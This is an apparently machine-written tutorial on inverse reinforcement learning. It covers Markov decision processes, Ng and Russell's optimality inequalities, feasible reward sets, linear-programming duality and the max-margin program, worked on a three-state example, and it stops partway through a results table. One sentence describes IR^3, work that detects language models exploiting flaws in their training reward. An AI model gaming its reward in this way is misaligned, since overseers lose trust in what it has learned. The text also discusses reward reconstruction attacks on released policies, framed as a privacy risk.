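# Recovering a reward function from an optimal policy: inverse reinforcement learning, its linear-programming form, and reward privacy

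## What does it mean to recover a reward from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from a policy or from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer supplies the reward and a program learns to act so as to collect as much of it as possible. In IRL, an analyst starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it the best available. Biologists can use IRL to model how animals forage, and engineers can use it to teach a robot from a human demonstration. It can also expose a reward that a system's owner wanted to keep secret.

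IRL is a form of inverse optimisation. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, describe ordinary optimisation as a process that takes an objective and constraints and returns a decision. Inverse optimisation takes decisions and returns an objective, or constraints, under which those decisions are optimal or nearly so. In IRL, each decision changes the situation for the next, so it needs a model of sequential choice.

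### Markov decision processes

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward function $R$, which attaches a number to each state;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, which sets how much a later reward counts against an earlier one.

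"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Some authors let the reward depend on the action as well as the state, or on the state that the action leads to. Arora and Doshi (2018) list all three forms in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The example below uses rewards that depend only on the state, as the first IRL algorithms did.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. It may also give probabilities over actions, but a deterministic rule is enough for now. To compare policies one needs a measure of how well each does in the long run, and the value function is that measure. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ for ever, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$:

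$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now. A reward of 1 at every step, starting now, is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

An infinite sum is awkward to work with, but it has a convenient structure. The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next. This is the Bellman equation:

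$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

There is one such equation for each state, and together they determine all the values. The second function, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is how much reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$, whether or not $\pi$ prescribes it, and follows $\pi$ from then on.

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

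A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Checking this directly would mean comparing it with every rival, and even a modest environment has a great many. The Q-function gives a much cheaper test. A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, the action it picks has a Q-value at least as high as that of any other action:

$$Q^{\pi}(s, \pi(s)) \geq Q^{\pi}(s, a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

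Checking one-step departures is enough because, by a standard result in dynamic programming, if no single departure from a policy improves on it, no longer series of departures does either. IRL relies heavily on this test. It can check whether a policy is optimal for a known reward, or, when the policy is known and the reward is not, give a list of conditions that the reward must meet.

### A three-state example

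In a simple example, an agent moves along a row of three states, numbered 1, 2 and 3 from left to right. It has two actions, left and right, which always move it one state in that direction, or leave it in place if it is already at that end. At each step, before moving, the agent collects the reward for its current state, which is 1 in state 3 and 0 elsewhere. The discount factor is 0.9.

To solve the problem forwards, we first guess that moving right is always the best action. An agent in state 3 then pushes against the wall and earns 1 at every step, so $V(3) = 10$. Moving right from state 2 earns nothing and leads to state 3, so $V(2) = 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. State 1 is one step further back, so $V(1) = 0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$.

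The guess still has to pass the test. For each state, the table gives the Q-value of going right, the Q-value of going left once and then right forever, and the difference between them.

| State | Value | Q, right | Q, left | Right beats left by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 7.29 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 0.9 |

Moving right has a strictly higher value than moving left in every state, so "always right" is the only optimal policy. The gap between the two values is largest in state 2, where moving left puts the agent in state 1 instead of state 3 and sets it back two steps. In states 1 and 3, moving left sets it back only one step. The current state's reward does not directly affect the gap, because the agent collects it whichever way it moves. In state 2, for instance, the gap is $0.9 \times (10 - 8.1) = 1.71$, the discounted difference between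 the values of the two destinations.

Guessing works here because the example is tiny. A computer would normally use value iteration, which starts from any values, such as zero everywhere, and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the highest available $R(s) + \gamma V(s')$. Starting from zero, the first three passes give (0, 0, 1), then (0, 0.9, 1.9), then (0.81, 1.71, 2.71). The largest error shrinks by a tenth at each pass, and the values converge to (8.1, 9, 10).

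### The inverse problem

An analyst who doesn't know the reward wants to work out $R(1)$, $R(2)$ and $R(3)$ from the agent's behaviour. The analyst has the map of the three states, knows what each action does and that the discount factor is 0.9, and sees that the agent always goes right. The true answer is (0, 0, 1), but many other triples make the same policy optimal, including (0, 0, 0).

The analyst has a policy $\pi$ and an MDP whose reward function is missing, and looks for a reward $R$ under which $\pi$ is optimal. The basic version of the problem makes three assumptions.

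*The analyst knows the dynamics*, meaning the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. This assumption is stronger than the one in the informal statement in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, which starts from measurements of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances and adds a model of the environment only "if available".

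*The analyst has the full policy*, meaning the action the agent would take in every state, including those it seldom visits. In practice, people more often have trajectories, which are records of the states an agent visited and the actions it took.

*The agent is exactly optimal.* It makes no mistakes and does not try to mislead observers. In *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) call the assumption that demonstrations are honest a notable limitation of IRL.

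Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that long observation can completely replace the first two assumptions in one setting. If every pair of state and action keeps occurring, the analyst can count how often the agent chose each action in each state, and how often each choice led to each next state. Both sets of frequencies converge on the true probabilities. But a deterministic optimal agent does not try every action in every state. In the three-state example, the agent walks from 1 to 2 to 3 and stays there, so an observer never sees a move to the left and has to learn what it does from some other source.

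Cao and colleagues also separate two easily confused tasks. The first is estimating a policy from records of behaviour, a statistical problem that more data helps to solve. The second is inferring a reward from a policy, which remains difficult even when the analyst knows the policy perfectly.

### Origins and first uses

The question of how to recover a reward from behaviour predates the term "inverse reinforcement learning". Cao and colleagues trace it to the early years of optimal control theory, when Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer of an optimal controller can recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost it minimises. Control theorists call this problem inverse optimal control. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s to infer people's utility functions from their choices. In 1976, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa studied a static case in which each action has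 an immediate outcome, and in 1978 Thomas Sargent studied a dynamic case using labour demand over time.

A second economic tradition, dynamic discrete choice, dates back to John Rust's work in 1987. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the standard dynamic discrete choice model is the same as a widely used form of IRL when their assumptions about randomness match. The two communities had studied this model for decades using almost completely different vocabularies.

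The starting point in machine learning is Stuart Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), a three-page paper for a conference on learning theory. Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Russell, presented the first algorithms. It described all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, then gave three methods for choosing one. Two of the methods require the entire policy. The first handles a finite table of states, and the second handles large or infinite state spaces by writing the reward as a weighted sum of given features. The third method works from a finite set of trajectories, which Ng and Russell considered more realistic. Their way of choosing among the candidate rewards led to a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

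Ng and Russell gave two motives for recovering a reward. The first was scientific, to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) cite bee foraging and birdsong as examples from Ng and Russell's introduction. A biologist can watch where a bee goes but cannot directly observe how it weighs nectar against distance or risk. The second motive was apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a skill from an expert's demonstrations. Writing a reward by hand often takes a lot of trial and error because real tasks involve several conflicting goals. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known early success in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

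Russell's reason for recovering a reward instead of copying the expert's actions, as Arora and Doshi report it, is that a reward carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. Suppose the controls in the three-state example are swapped, so that the action called "right" now moves the agent left. The old policy then takes the agent to state 1, where it earns nothing forever. The old reward is still correct, and solving the problem again with it gives the new best policy. Robert Lucas made a version of the same point in his critique of economic forecasting models, which Cao and colleagues cite. He argued that knowing what people did before is not enough to predict what they will do after the rules change. The argument for recovering a reward holds only if the recovered reward is the right one, or close to it, and not merely one that fits the old behaviour.

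The range of uses has since grown. Kang's examples include shoppers' use of coupons and physicians' treatment decisions, from which a health economist might estimate how doctors trade risk against benefit. *IR$^3$* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It compares a model's responses before and after fine-tuning on human feedback and reconstructs a reward that would explain the change. The aim is to detect when the model has learned to exploit flaws in its training reward.

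### Why an observer may want the reward

None of these cases involves an owner who objects to the analysis, but some owners would. Forest rangers patrol to monitor animal populations, and a planner that schedules their routes has a reward function that weights each area by its importance. Poachers who watch the patrols for long enough could work out which areas have the highest reward, and hence where the animals are. Chirra and colleagues use this example, along with urban policing, where the reward for each district may depend on its crime rate and its wealth. Arora and Doshi's list of IRL applications includes getting past a perimeter patrol by learning the patrollers' preferences and route. The monograph *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) also covers the observer's problem, in this case inferring the objective of an adversary's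 adaptive sensor.

Rewards can also contain personal data. The designers of a recommendation system may build its reward signals from users' past ratings, purchases or viewing records. Wang and Hegde (2019), in *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous Spaces*, warn that someone who repeatedly queries the trained system could infer parts of that history. They regard the reward as the most vulnerable and most valuable thing to protect, ahead of the states the agent visited and the environment's dynamics.

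Gohari, Hale and Topcu (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Policy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a corporation's investments may also reveal what it knows about the market. They model this knowledge as transition probabilities. A firm's aims, such as how much profit it would give up for market share, belong in the reward, but its investments could reveal those too.

Encryption does not solve this, because the behaviour itself reveals information about the reward. In *Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes*, Benvenuti, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) observe that a car in traffic is visible to other cars and a household's power use is visible to the utility company, however well their messages are protected. They add that an observer can do harm without recovering the entire reward function. For example, a poacher only needs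 to know which valley has the highest reward.

In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) used the name "reward reconstruction attack" for running IRL on a released policy to learn a reward that was meant to stay secret. Their attacker knows the environment and the policy but not the reward. In the three-state example, the attacker knows the map, the discount factor and the rule "always go right", but not the three reward numbers.

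## Which rewards make an observed policy optimal?

The Q-value test is a set of linear inequalities in the unknown reward, and a reward makes the observed policy optimal exactly when it satisfies all of them. Ng and Russell derived these inequalities in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* for rewards that depend only on the state.

### Deriving the condition

Suppose there are $n$ states. Write the rewards as a column of $n$ numbers, $R$, and the values under the observed policy $\pi$ as another column, $V$. For each action $a$, let $P_a$ be the $n \times n$ matrix whose row $s$ holds the probabilities of landing in each state after taking $a$ in state $s$. The matrix $P_\pi$ takes each of its rows from the action that $\pi$ prescribes in that state. The Bellman equations for all the states then fit on one line:

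$$V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$$

Moving the values to one side gives $(I - \gamma P_\pi)V = R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and so

$$V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$$

The matrix $I - \gamma P_\pi$ always has an inverse. Each row of $P_\pi$ sums to 1 and $\gamma$ is less than 1, so the series $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots$ converges, and its sum is the inverse. The entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the expected number of visits to $s'$ by an agent that starts in $s$, where a visit $t$ steps away counts as $\gamma^t$. A state's value is therefore a weighted sum of the rewards, and the weights depend only on the policy and the dynamics, both of which the analyst knows.

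Now apply the test. In state $s$, the prescribed action must do at least as well as any other action $a$:

$$R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s) V(s') \geq R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_a(s' \mid s) V(s')$$

The agent collects $R(s)$ either way, so it cancels. Dividing by $\gamma$, which must be above 0 here, leaves a comparison of expected next values, $P_\pi V \geq P_a V$. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, presents these steps as a chain of equivalences, each of which also runs backwards. Substituting the formula for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

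$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \geq 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

The inequality applies row by row, with one row for each state. In states where $a$ is the prescribed action, the row is all zeros and the inequality holds trivially. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, that leaves $n(k-1)$ inequalities that can rule out a reward function.

### Why the condition is necessary and sufficient

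The condition is necessary for $\pi$ to be optimal. Suppose the inequality fails for action $a$ in state $s$. An agent that takes $a$ once in $s$ and then returns to $\pi$ earns more than $V(s)$. If it takes $a$ every time it reaches $s$, it repeats that gain on each visit. This policy is better than $\pi$, so $\pi$ is not optimal.

Sufficiency rests on the result that checking single departures is enough, which has a short proof. Let $\pi'$ be any rival. Since no single action improves on $\pi$, one step of $\pi'$ followed by $\pi$ cannot do so either:

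$$V \geq R + \gamma P_{\pi'} V$$

The matrix $P_{\pi'}$ has no negative entries, so multiplying both sides by it preserves the inequality. We can therefore replace the $V$ on the right with the smaller quantity $R + \gamma P_{\pi'} V$, which gives

$$V \geq R + \gamma P_{\pi'} R + \gamma^2 P_{\pi'}^2 V$$

After $m$ rounds, the right-hand side is the reward from the first $m$ steps of $\pi'$ plus a remainder of order $\gamma^m$. The remainder vanishes as $m$ grows, leaving $V \geq V^{\pi'}$. The argument also covers policies that choose actions at random, because the rows of their transition matrices are weighted averages of the rows for single actions.

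Dong and Wang (2024), in *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that $\pi$ is the only optimal policy if and only if the inequalities are strict. This applies to the actions that $\pi$ does not prescribe, since the rows for prescribed actions are always zero. If every inequality is strict, a policy that differs from $\pi$ in some state loses value there on the first step and cannot recover it later. If one is an equality, the agent can switch to the tied action in that state without losing value, so a second policy is also optimal. Two actions with identical effects tie under every reward.

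### The condition in the three-state example

Write $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$ for the three unknown rewards. Under "always right", an agent in state 3 stays there, so $V(3) = 10R_3$. Working backwards, $V(2) = R_2 + 9R_3$ and $V(1) = R_1 + 0.9R_2 + 8.1R_3$. In matrix form:

$$(I - 0.9P_\pi)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 8.1 \\ 0 & 1 & 9 \\ 0 & 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row sums to 10, the discounted length of an endless walk.

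Left is the only other action, so there are three inequalities. In state 1, moving right leads to state 2 and moving left leaves the agent in state 1, so the condition is $V(2) \geq V(1)$. In state 2 it is $V(3) \geq V(1)$, and in state 3 it is $V(3) \geq V(2)$. Written out in terms of the rewards:

$$-R_1 + 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3 \geq 0$$
$$-R_1 - 0.9R_2 + 1.9R_3 \geq 0$$
$$R_3 - R_2 \geq 0$$

The table gives the left-hand sides for seven candidate rewards.

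| $(R_1, R_2, R_3)$ | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Is "always right" optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1 | Yes, uniquely |
| (0.5, 0, 1) | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1 | Yes, uniquely |
| (−3, −1, 0) | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1 | Yes, uniquely |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes, with a tie in state 3 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes, but so is every policy |
| (1, 0, 1) | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | No |
| (0, 2, 1) | 1.1 | 0.1 | −1 | No |

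The first row is the true reward. Multiplying its three numbers by 0.9 gives 0.81, 1.71 and 0.9, the gaps between right and left found earlier.

The rewards in the third row are all penalties, which shrink as the agent moves right. An analyst who sees only the policy cannot tell whether the agent is seeking state 3 or getting away from state 1.

The reward (1, 0, 1) narrowly fails to make always going right optimal. States 1 and 3 have the same reward, but an agent moving from one to the other must pass through state 2, which has a reward of 0. An agent in state 1 gets a return of 10 by staying put and only 9.1 by always going right.

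### The shape of the feasible reward set

The rewards that satisfy every inequality make up the feasible reward set. Each inequality requires a fixed weighted sum of the rewards to be at least zero, so its solutions form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The feasible set is the intersection of these half-spaces, which is a convex cone. Multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number or adding two feasible rewards therefore gives another feasible reward, and so does taking a weighted average.

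In the three-state example, the second inequality is the sum of the other two, so it excludes no additional rewards. The feasible set is the wedge defined by $R_2 \leq R_3$ and $R_1 \leq 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3$. This set is large, since about 32% of draws would land in it if someone drew the three rewards independently from a bell curve centred on zero.

The two faces of the wedge meet along the line of constant rewards, where $R_1 = R_2 = R_3$. Constant rewards satisfy the condition for every policy in every MDP. If every state has reward $c$, every policy has value $c/(1-\gamma)$ from every starting state, and all the inequalities become $0 \geq 0$. These rewards, including zero, are degenerate because they make every policy optimal and so can't explain any particular one. Adding a constant to a feasible reward gives another feasible reward, because it shifts the value of every policy by the same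 amount. Ng and Russell use "degeneracy" more broadly, to mean that a large set of rewards fits any one policy.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort finite problems into three regimes. In the first, some reward makes the observed policy strictly optimal, and then infinitely many do, even if we count multiples of a reward as the same. In the second, non-zero rewards make the policy optimal, but always with at least one tie between actions. In the third, only the zero reward makes it optimal. This third regime is empty, because a non-zero constant reward, such as 5 everywhere, makes every policy optimal. A weaker version does occur, in which only constant rewards make the observed policy optimal.

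The three-state example contains such a case. Suppose the agent goes left in state 1, right in state 2 and left in state 3. The inequalities are then $V(1) \geq V(2)$, $V(3) \geq V(1)$ and $V(2) \geq V(3)$. They form a cycle, so all three values must be equal, which happens only if all three rewards are equal. No informative reward on states therefore makes this policy optimal. A reward on actions that gives 1 for each prescribed action and 0 for the others makes it the unique optimum.

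### Rewards that depend on the action

Many tasks need rewards of that kind, for example because one action uses more fuel than another. Write the reward as $r(s,a)$. It no longer cancels from the two sides of the test, which becomes

$$V^\pi(s) \geq r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) V^\pi(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

The right-hand side is $Q^\pi(s,a)$. The difference $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is the advantage of action $a$ in state $s$. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) defines the feasible reward set as the rewards for which no action has a positive advantage in any state.

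Linear programming offers a second way to describe this set. It starts from where the policy takes the agent, which an analyst can estimate from recorded trajectories. The description uses the policy's occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which the agent visits each pair of state and action. If $\mu_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, then

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)$$

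The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies sum to 1. If the agent in the example starts in state 1 and always goes right, its frequencies are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.81 for going right in states 1, 2 and 3, and zero for going left in any state. The three nonzero frequencies are the entries in the first row of the inverse matrix, divided by 10.

The policy's expected return, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is the sum of $r(s,a)\,d^\pi(s,a)$ over all state-action pairs, or $r^\top d^\pi$ in vector notation. With the true reward, this is 0.81, a tenth of $V(1) = 8.1$. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the occupancy measures of all policies fill a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners come from deterministic policies. Finding the best policy therefore means maximizing the linear function $r^\top d$ over this polytope, which is a linear program.

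To write down the polytope we need a matrix $M$ with one row for each state and one column for each pair of state and action. Its entries are

$$M(s', (s,a)) = \mathbf{1}\{s' = s\} - \gamma P(s' \mid s,a)$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{s'=s\}$ is 1 if the two states are the same and 0 otherwise. Non-negative frequencies $d$ belong to some policy exactly when $Md = (1-\gamma)\mu_0$. This is a balance of flows: the frequency of visits to a state must equal the frequency of starting there plus the discounted frequency of arriving from elsewhere.

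Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, set out the two linear programs that result. The first chooses the frequencies $d$ and the second chooses a vector $v$ with one number for each state:

$$\max_{d \geq 0} \; r^\top d \quad \text{subject to} \quad Md = (1-\gamma)\mu_0$$
$$\min_{v} \; (1-\gamma)\mu_0^\top v \quad \text{subject to} \quad M^\top v \geq r$$

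The entry of $M^\top v$ for a pair $(s,a)$ is $v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) v(s')$. The constraint in the second program therefore requires $v(s)$ to be at least the reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, for every action. Any $v$ that meets this constraint is at least the optimal value in every state, and the minimisation lowers it to the optimal value in every state that an optimal policy can reach from the start.

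Each program is the dual of the other, and the two reach the same optimum. To see what this implies about the reward, take any $v$ that meets the constraint and subtract the policy's return from the second objective. Since $Md^\pi = (1-\gamma)\mu_0$,

$$(1-\gamma)\mu_0^\top v - r^\top d^\pi = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,\big[(M^\top v)(s,a) - r(s,a)\big]$$

The left-hand side is the duality gap. Every term on the right is a frequency multiplied by the slack in one constraint, and neither is negative. The gap is zero only if the slack is zero wherever the policy goes. So the policy is optimal from its starting states exactly when some $v$ satisfies two conditions:

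$$M^\top v \geq r \quad \text{and} \quad (1-\gamma)\mu_0^\top v = r^\top d^\pi$$

For the true reward in the example, take $v = (8.1, 9, 10)$.

| State and action | $M^\top v$ | $r$ | Slack | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 1, right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2, left | 1.71 | 0 | 1.71 | 0 |
| 2, right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 3, left | 1.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3, right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 |

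In every row either the slack or the frequency is zero, so the gap is zero. The slacks for going left match the earlier differences between right and left.

### When the two forms agree

The two forms describe the same set if the policy reaches every state from its starting points. Suppose first that a reward passes the Q-value test, and choose $v = V^\pi$. The test becomes the constraint $M^\top v \geq r$. By the Bellman equation, the slack is zero for every action the policy prescribes, so the gap is also zero.

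Conversely, suppose some $v$ satisfies both duality conditions. Zero slack at the prescribed actions means $v(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s)) v(s')$ in every visited state. These are the Bellman equations for $\pi$, which have only one solution, so $v = V^\pi$. The constraint then becomes the Q-value test. If the reward depends only on the state, $R(s)$ cancels as before and the constraint reduces to Ng and Russell's matrix inequality.

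If the policy never visits some states, the duality form allows more rewards. Suppose the agent starts in state 3 and never leaves. The reward (1, 0, 1), which failed before, now satisfies both conditions with $v = (10, 9, 10)$. Staying in state 3 is optimal from there. "Always right" is still suboptimal in state 1, but this agent never reaches state 1. An analyst can rule this reward out with the whole policy but not with records of this agent alone.

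In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) prove that the duality form also holds for continuous states and actions, given some smoothness conditions, and for policies that choose at random or depend on the past. They use costs instead of rewards, which reverses the signs. The feasible set is still a convex cone and includes its boundary. For finite problems with a deterministic policy, their conditions reduce to Ng and Russell's.

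### Building feasible rewards

Rearranging the duality conditions gives a recipe for every feasible reward on states and actions, assuming again that the policy visits every state:

$$r(s,a) = v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) v(s') - \delta(s,a)$$

Each $v(s)$ can be any real number. The shortfall $\delta(s,a)$ must be zero for prescribed actions and can be any non-negative number for the rest. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the equivalent formula for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, and *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses it to study how errors in the estimated dynamics affect the feasible set.

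Setting every shortfall to zero makes all actions equally good, so each choice of $v$ produces a degenerate reward. In the example, these rewards fill a three-dimensional space, whereas they formed a line when rewards depended on the state alone. Most of them do not look degenerate. With $v = (1, 2, 3)$, the rewards for going right are −0.8, −0.7 and 0.3 in states 1, 2 and 3, and the rewards for going left are 0.1, 1.1 and 1.2. Going left has the larger immediate reward in every state, yet every policy is optimal, because going left leads to a state of lower value, which exactly cancels the extra reward. If we now subtract 0.1 from each reward for going left, "always right" becomes the only optimal policy, although going left still has the larger immediate reward in every state.

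Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) describe the same set geometrically in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They treat a reward as a direction in the space of occupancy measures. The feasible rewards are the directions in which no point of the polytope lies farther out than the observed policy's point. These directions form the normal cone at that point. If the point is a corner, it is the only optimum for rewards strictly inside the cone, and neighbouring corners are also optimal for rewards on the cone's boundary.

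No algorithm can output all of the infinitely many rewards in the feasible set, so *Reward Compatibility* (2025) calls the set a mere theoretical tool. But a finite list of inequalities describes the whole set, and checking a candidate reward takes only arithmetic. The paper also objects that the feasible set treats every reward outside it as equally wrong, which is harder to answer. In the example, the set excludes both (1, 0, 1), which misses by 0.1 in a single state, and (0, 0, −1), which fails in all three.

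The work also shows that learning the feasible set can take at least as many expert queries as there are states, even in large problems whose dynamics have a simple structure. Collecting that many is impractical when the expert is a human who has to be observed. An attacker trying to reconstruct the reward from a released policy avoids this problem because they can look up the policy's action in any state.

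## How does a linear program choose one of those rewards?

In the three-state example, the feasible reward set is a wedge containing infinitely many rewards, including zero, and the inequalities do not rank them. In their work on imperfect demonstrators, Kim and colleagues warn that a solver given only the constraints may return a constant reward, depending on its objective or how it breaks ties. Ng and Russell added a score that ranks the feasible rewards, and designed it so that finding the best one is a linear program.

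A linear program chooses values for several unknowns to maximize or minimize a weighted sum of them, called the objective. The weights are fixed, and each constraint requires another such sum to be at least, at most or exactly some fixed number. The constraints define a region with flat faces, and the objective increases at a constant rate in one direction. If the region is bounded, the objective therefore reaches its maximum at a corner, and sometimes along a whole edge or face. The simplex method moves from corner to corner without ever making the objective worse, while interior-point methods approach the answer through the inside of the region. Neither method can get stuck at a lower local maximum, because every local maximum in a linear program is also a global maximum.

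### The two preferences

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls its criteria "natural heuristics". The first is to pick the reward that best separates the observed policy from its rivals. Let $F_{ia}$ be row $i$ of the matrix $(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$ from the optimality condition. Then $F_{ia}R$ is the gain in expected next value from taking the prescribed action in state $i$ instead of $a$. The smallest of these gains, over all the other actions, is the margin over the next best action. Ng and Russell add up the margins of all the states:

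$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a \neq \pi(i)} F_{ia} R$$

Strictly, this is the margin in Q-values divided by $\gamma$. The constant factor does not affect which reward has the largest total.

Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one rules out a reward of zero everywhere. Skanda Vaidyanath's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a walk-through of the paper, explains that this requirement still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero. Maximising the margin steers the program away from those rewards. But doubling a reward doubles every margin, so the program also needs a bound $R_{\max}$ on the size of each state's reward to stop the margin from growing without limit.

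The second preference is for small rewards, on the view that they make a simpler explanation. Ng and Russell subtract $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute rewards, where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Each unit of reward incurs a penalty of $\lambda$, so a state gets a non-zero reward only if each unit adds at least $\lambda$ to the summed margin. If the penalty were squared instead, a small reward would incur almost no penalty, and nearly every state would end up with some reward. Chan and colleagues place the result among the "max-margin" methods, which later work on learning from demonstrations extended.

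### Making the score linear

A minimum and an absolute value are not weighted sums, so the score is not yet linear. The standard way to fix this is to replace each nonlinear term with an auxiliary variable.

A variable $t_i$ represents the margin in state $i$. The constraints $t_i \leq F_{ia}R$, one for every other action $a$, keep $t_i$ at or below the smallest gain. Since the objective adds $t_i$, the solver raises it until it equals the smallest gain at the optimum.

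A new variable $u_i$ replaces the absolute value $|R_i|$, and the constraint $-u_i \leq R_i \leq u_i$ keeps $u_i$ at least as large as $|R_i|$. The objective subtracts $\lambda u_i$, so for any positive $\lambda$ the solver lowers $u_i$ until it equals $|R_i|$. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, uses the same device to recover sparse signals from a few measurements. Both substitutions depend on the direction of the objective. If the objective favored large absolute values, $u_i$ could grow without limit and would no longer equal $|R_i|$.

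The full program is:

$$\max_{R,\,t,\,u} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

subject to, for every state $i$ and every action $a$ other than $\pi(i)$,

$$F_{ia}R \geq t_i, \qquad F_{ia}R \geq 0, \qquad -u_i \leq R_i \leq u_i, \qquad -R_{\max} \leq R_i \leq R_{\max}$$

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $3n$ variables. The first two groups have $n(k-1)$ constraints each and the last two have $2n$ each, for a total of $2n(k+1)$. The three-state example has 9 variables and 18 constraints. Some constraints are redundant, since requiring $t_i \geq 0$ could replace the whole second group.

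The policy and the dynamics determine everything in the program except $\lambda$ and $R_{\max}$, so an attacker who has a released policy and a map of the environment can write the program down as easily as a biologist can.

### Solving the three-state example

The example has only one rival action, so the minimum over actions disappears and each state's margin is the expression found earlier:

$$-R_1 + 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3, \qquad -R_1 - 0.9R_2 + 1.9R_3, \qquad R_3 - R_2$$

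Adding them and subtracting the penalty gives the objective, with each reward between −1 and 1:

$$-2R_1 - 1.8R_2 + 3.8R_3 - \lambda\big(|R_1| + |R_2| + |R_3|\big)$$

Each reward appears in separate terms of the objective, so we can choose the three independently and then check the optimality constraints. Each unit by which $R_1$ falls below 0 adds 2 to the objective and subtracts $\lambda$, so the best choice is −1 when $\lambda$ is below 2 and 0 when it is above. Similarly, $R_2$ is −1 for $\lambda$ below 1.8 and 0 above, and $R_3$ is 1 for $\lambda$ below 3.8 and 0 above. Every resulting combination satisfies the constraints, so these choices also solve the constrained problem.

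| Penalty weight λ | Chosen reward | Margins in states 1, 2, 3 | Summed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.8 | (−1, −1, 1) | 1.8, 3.8, 2 | 7.6 |
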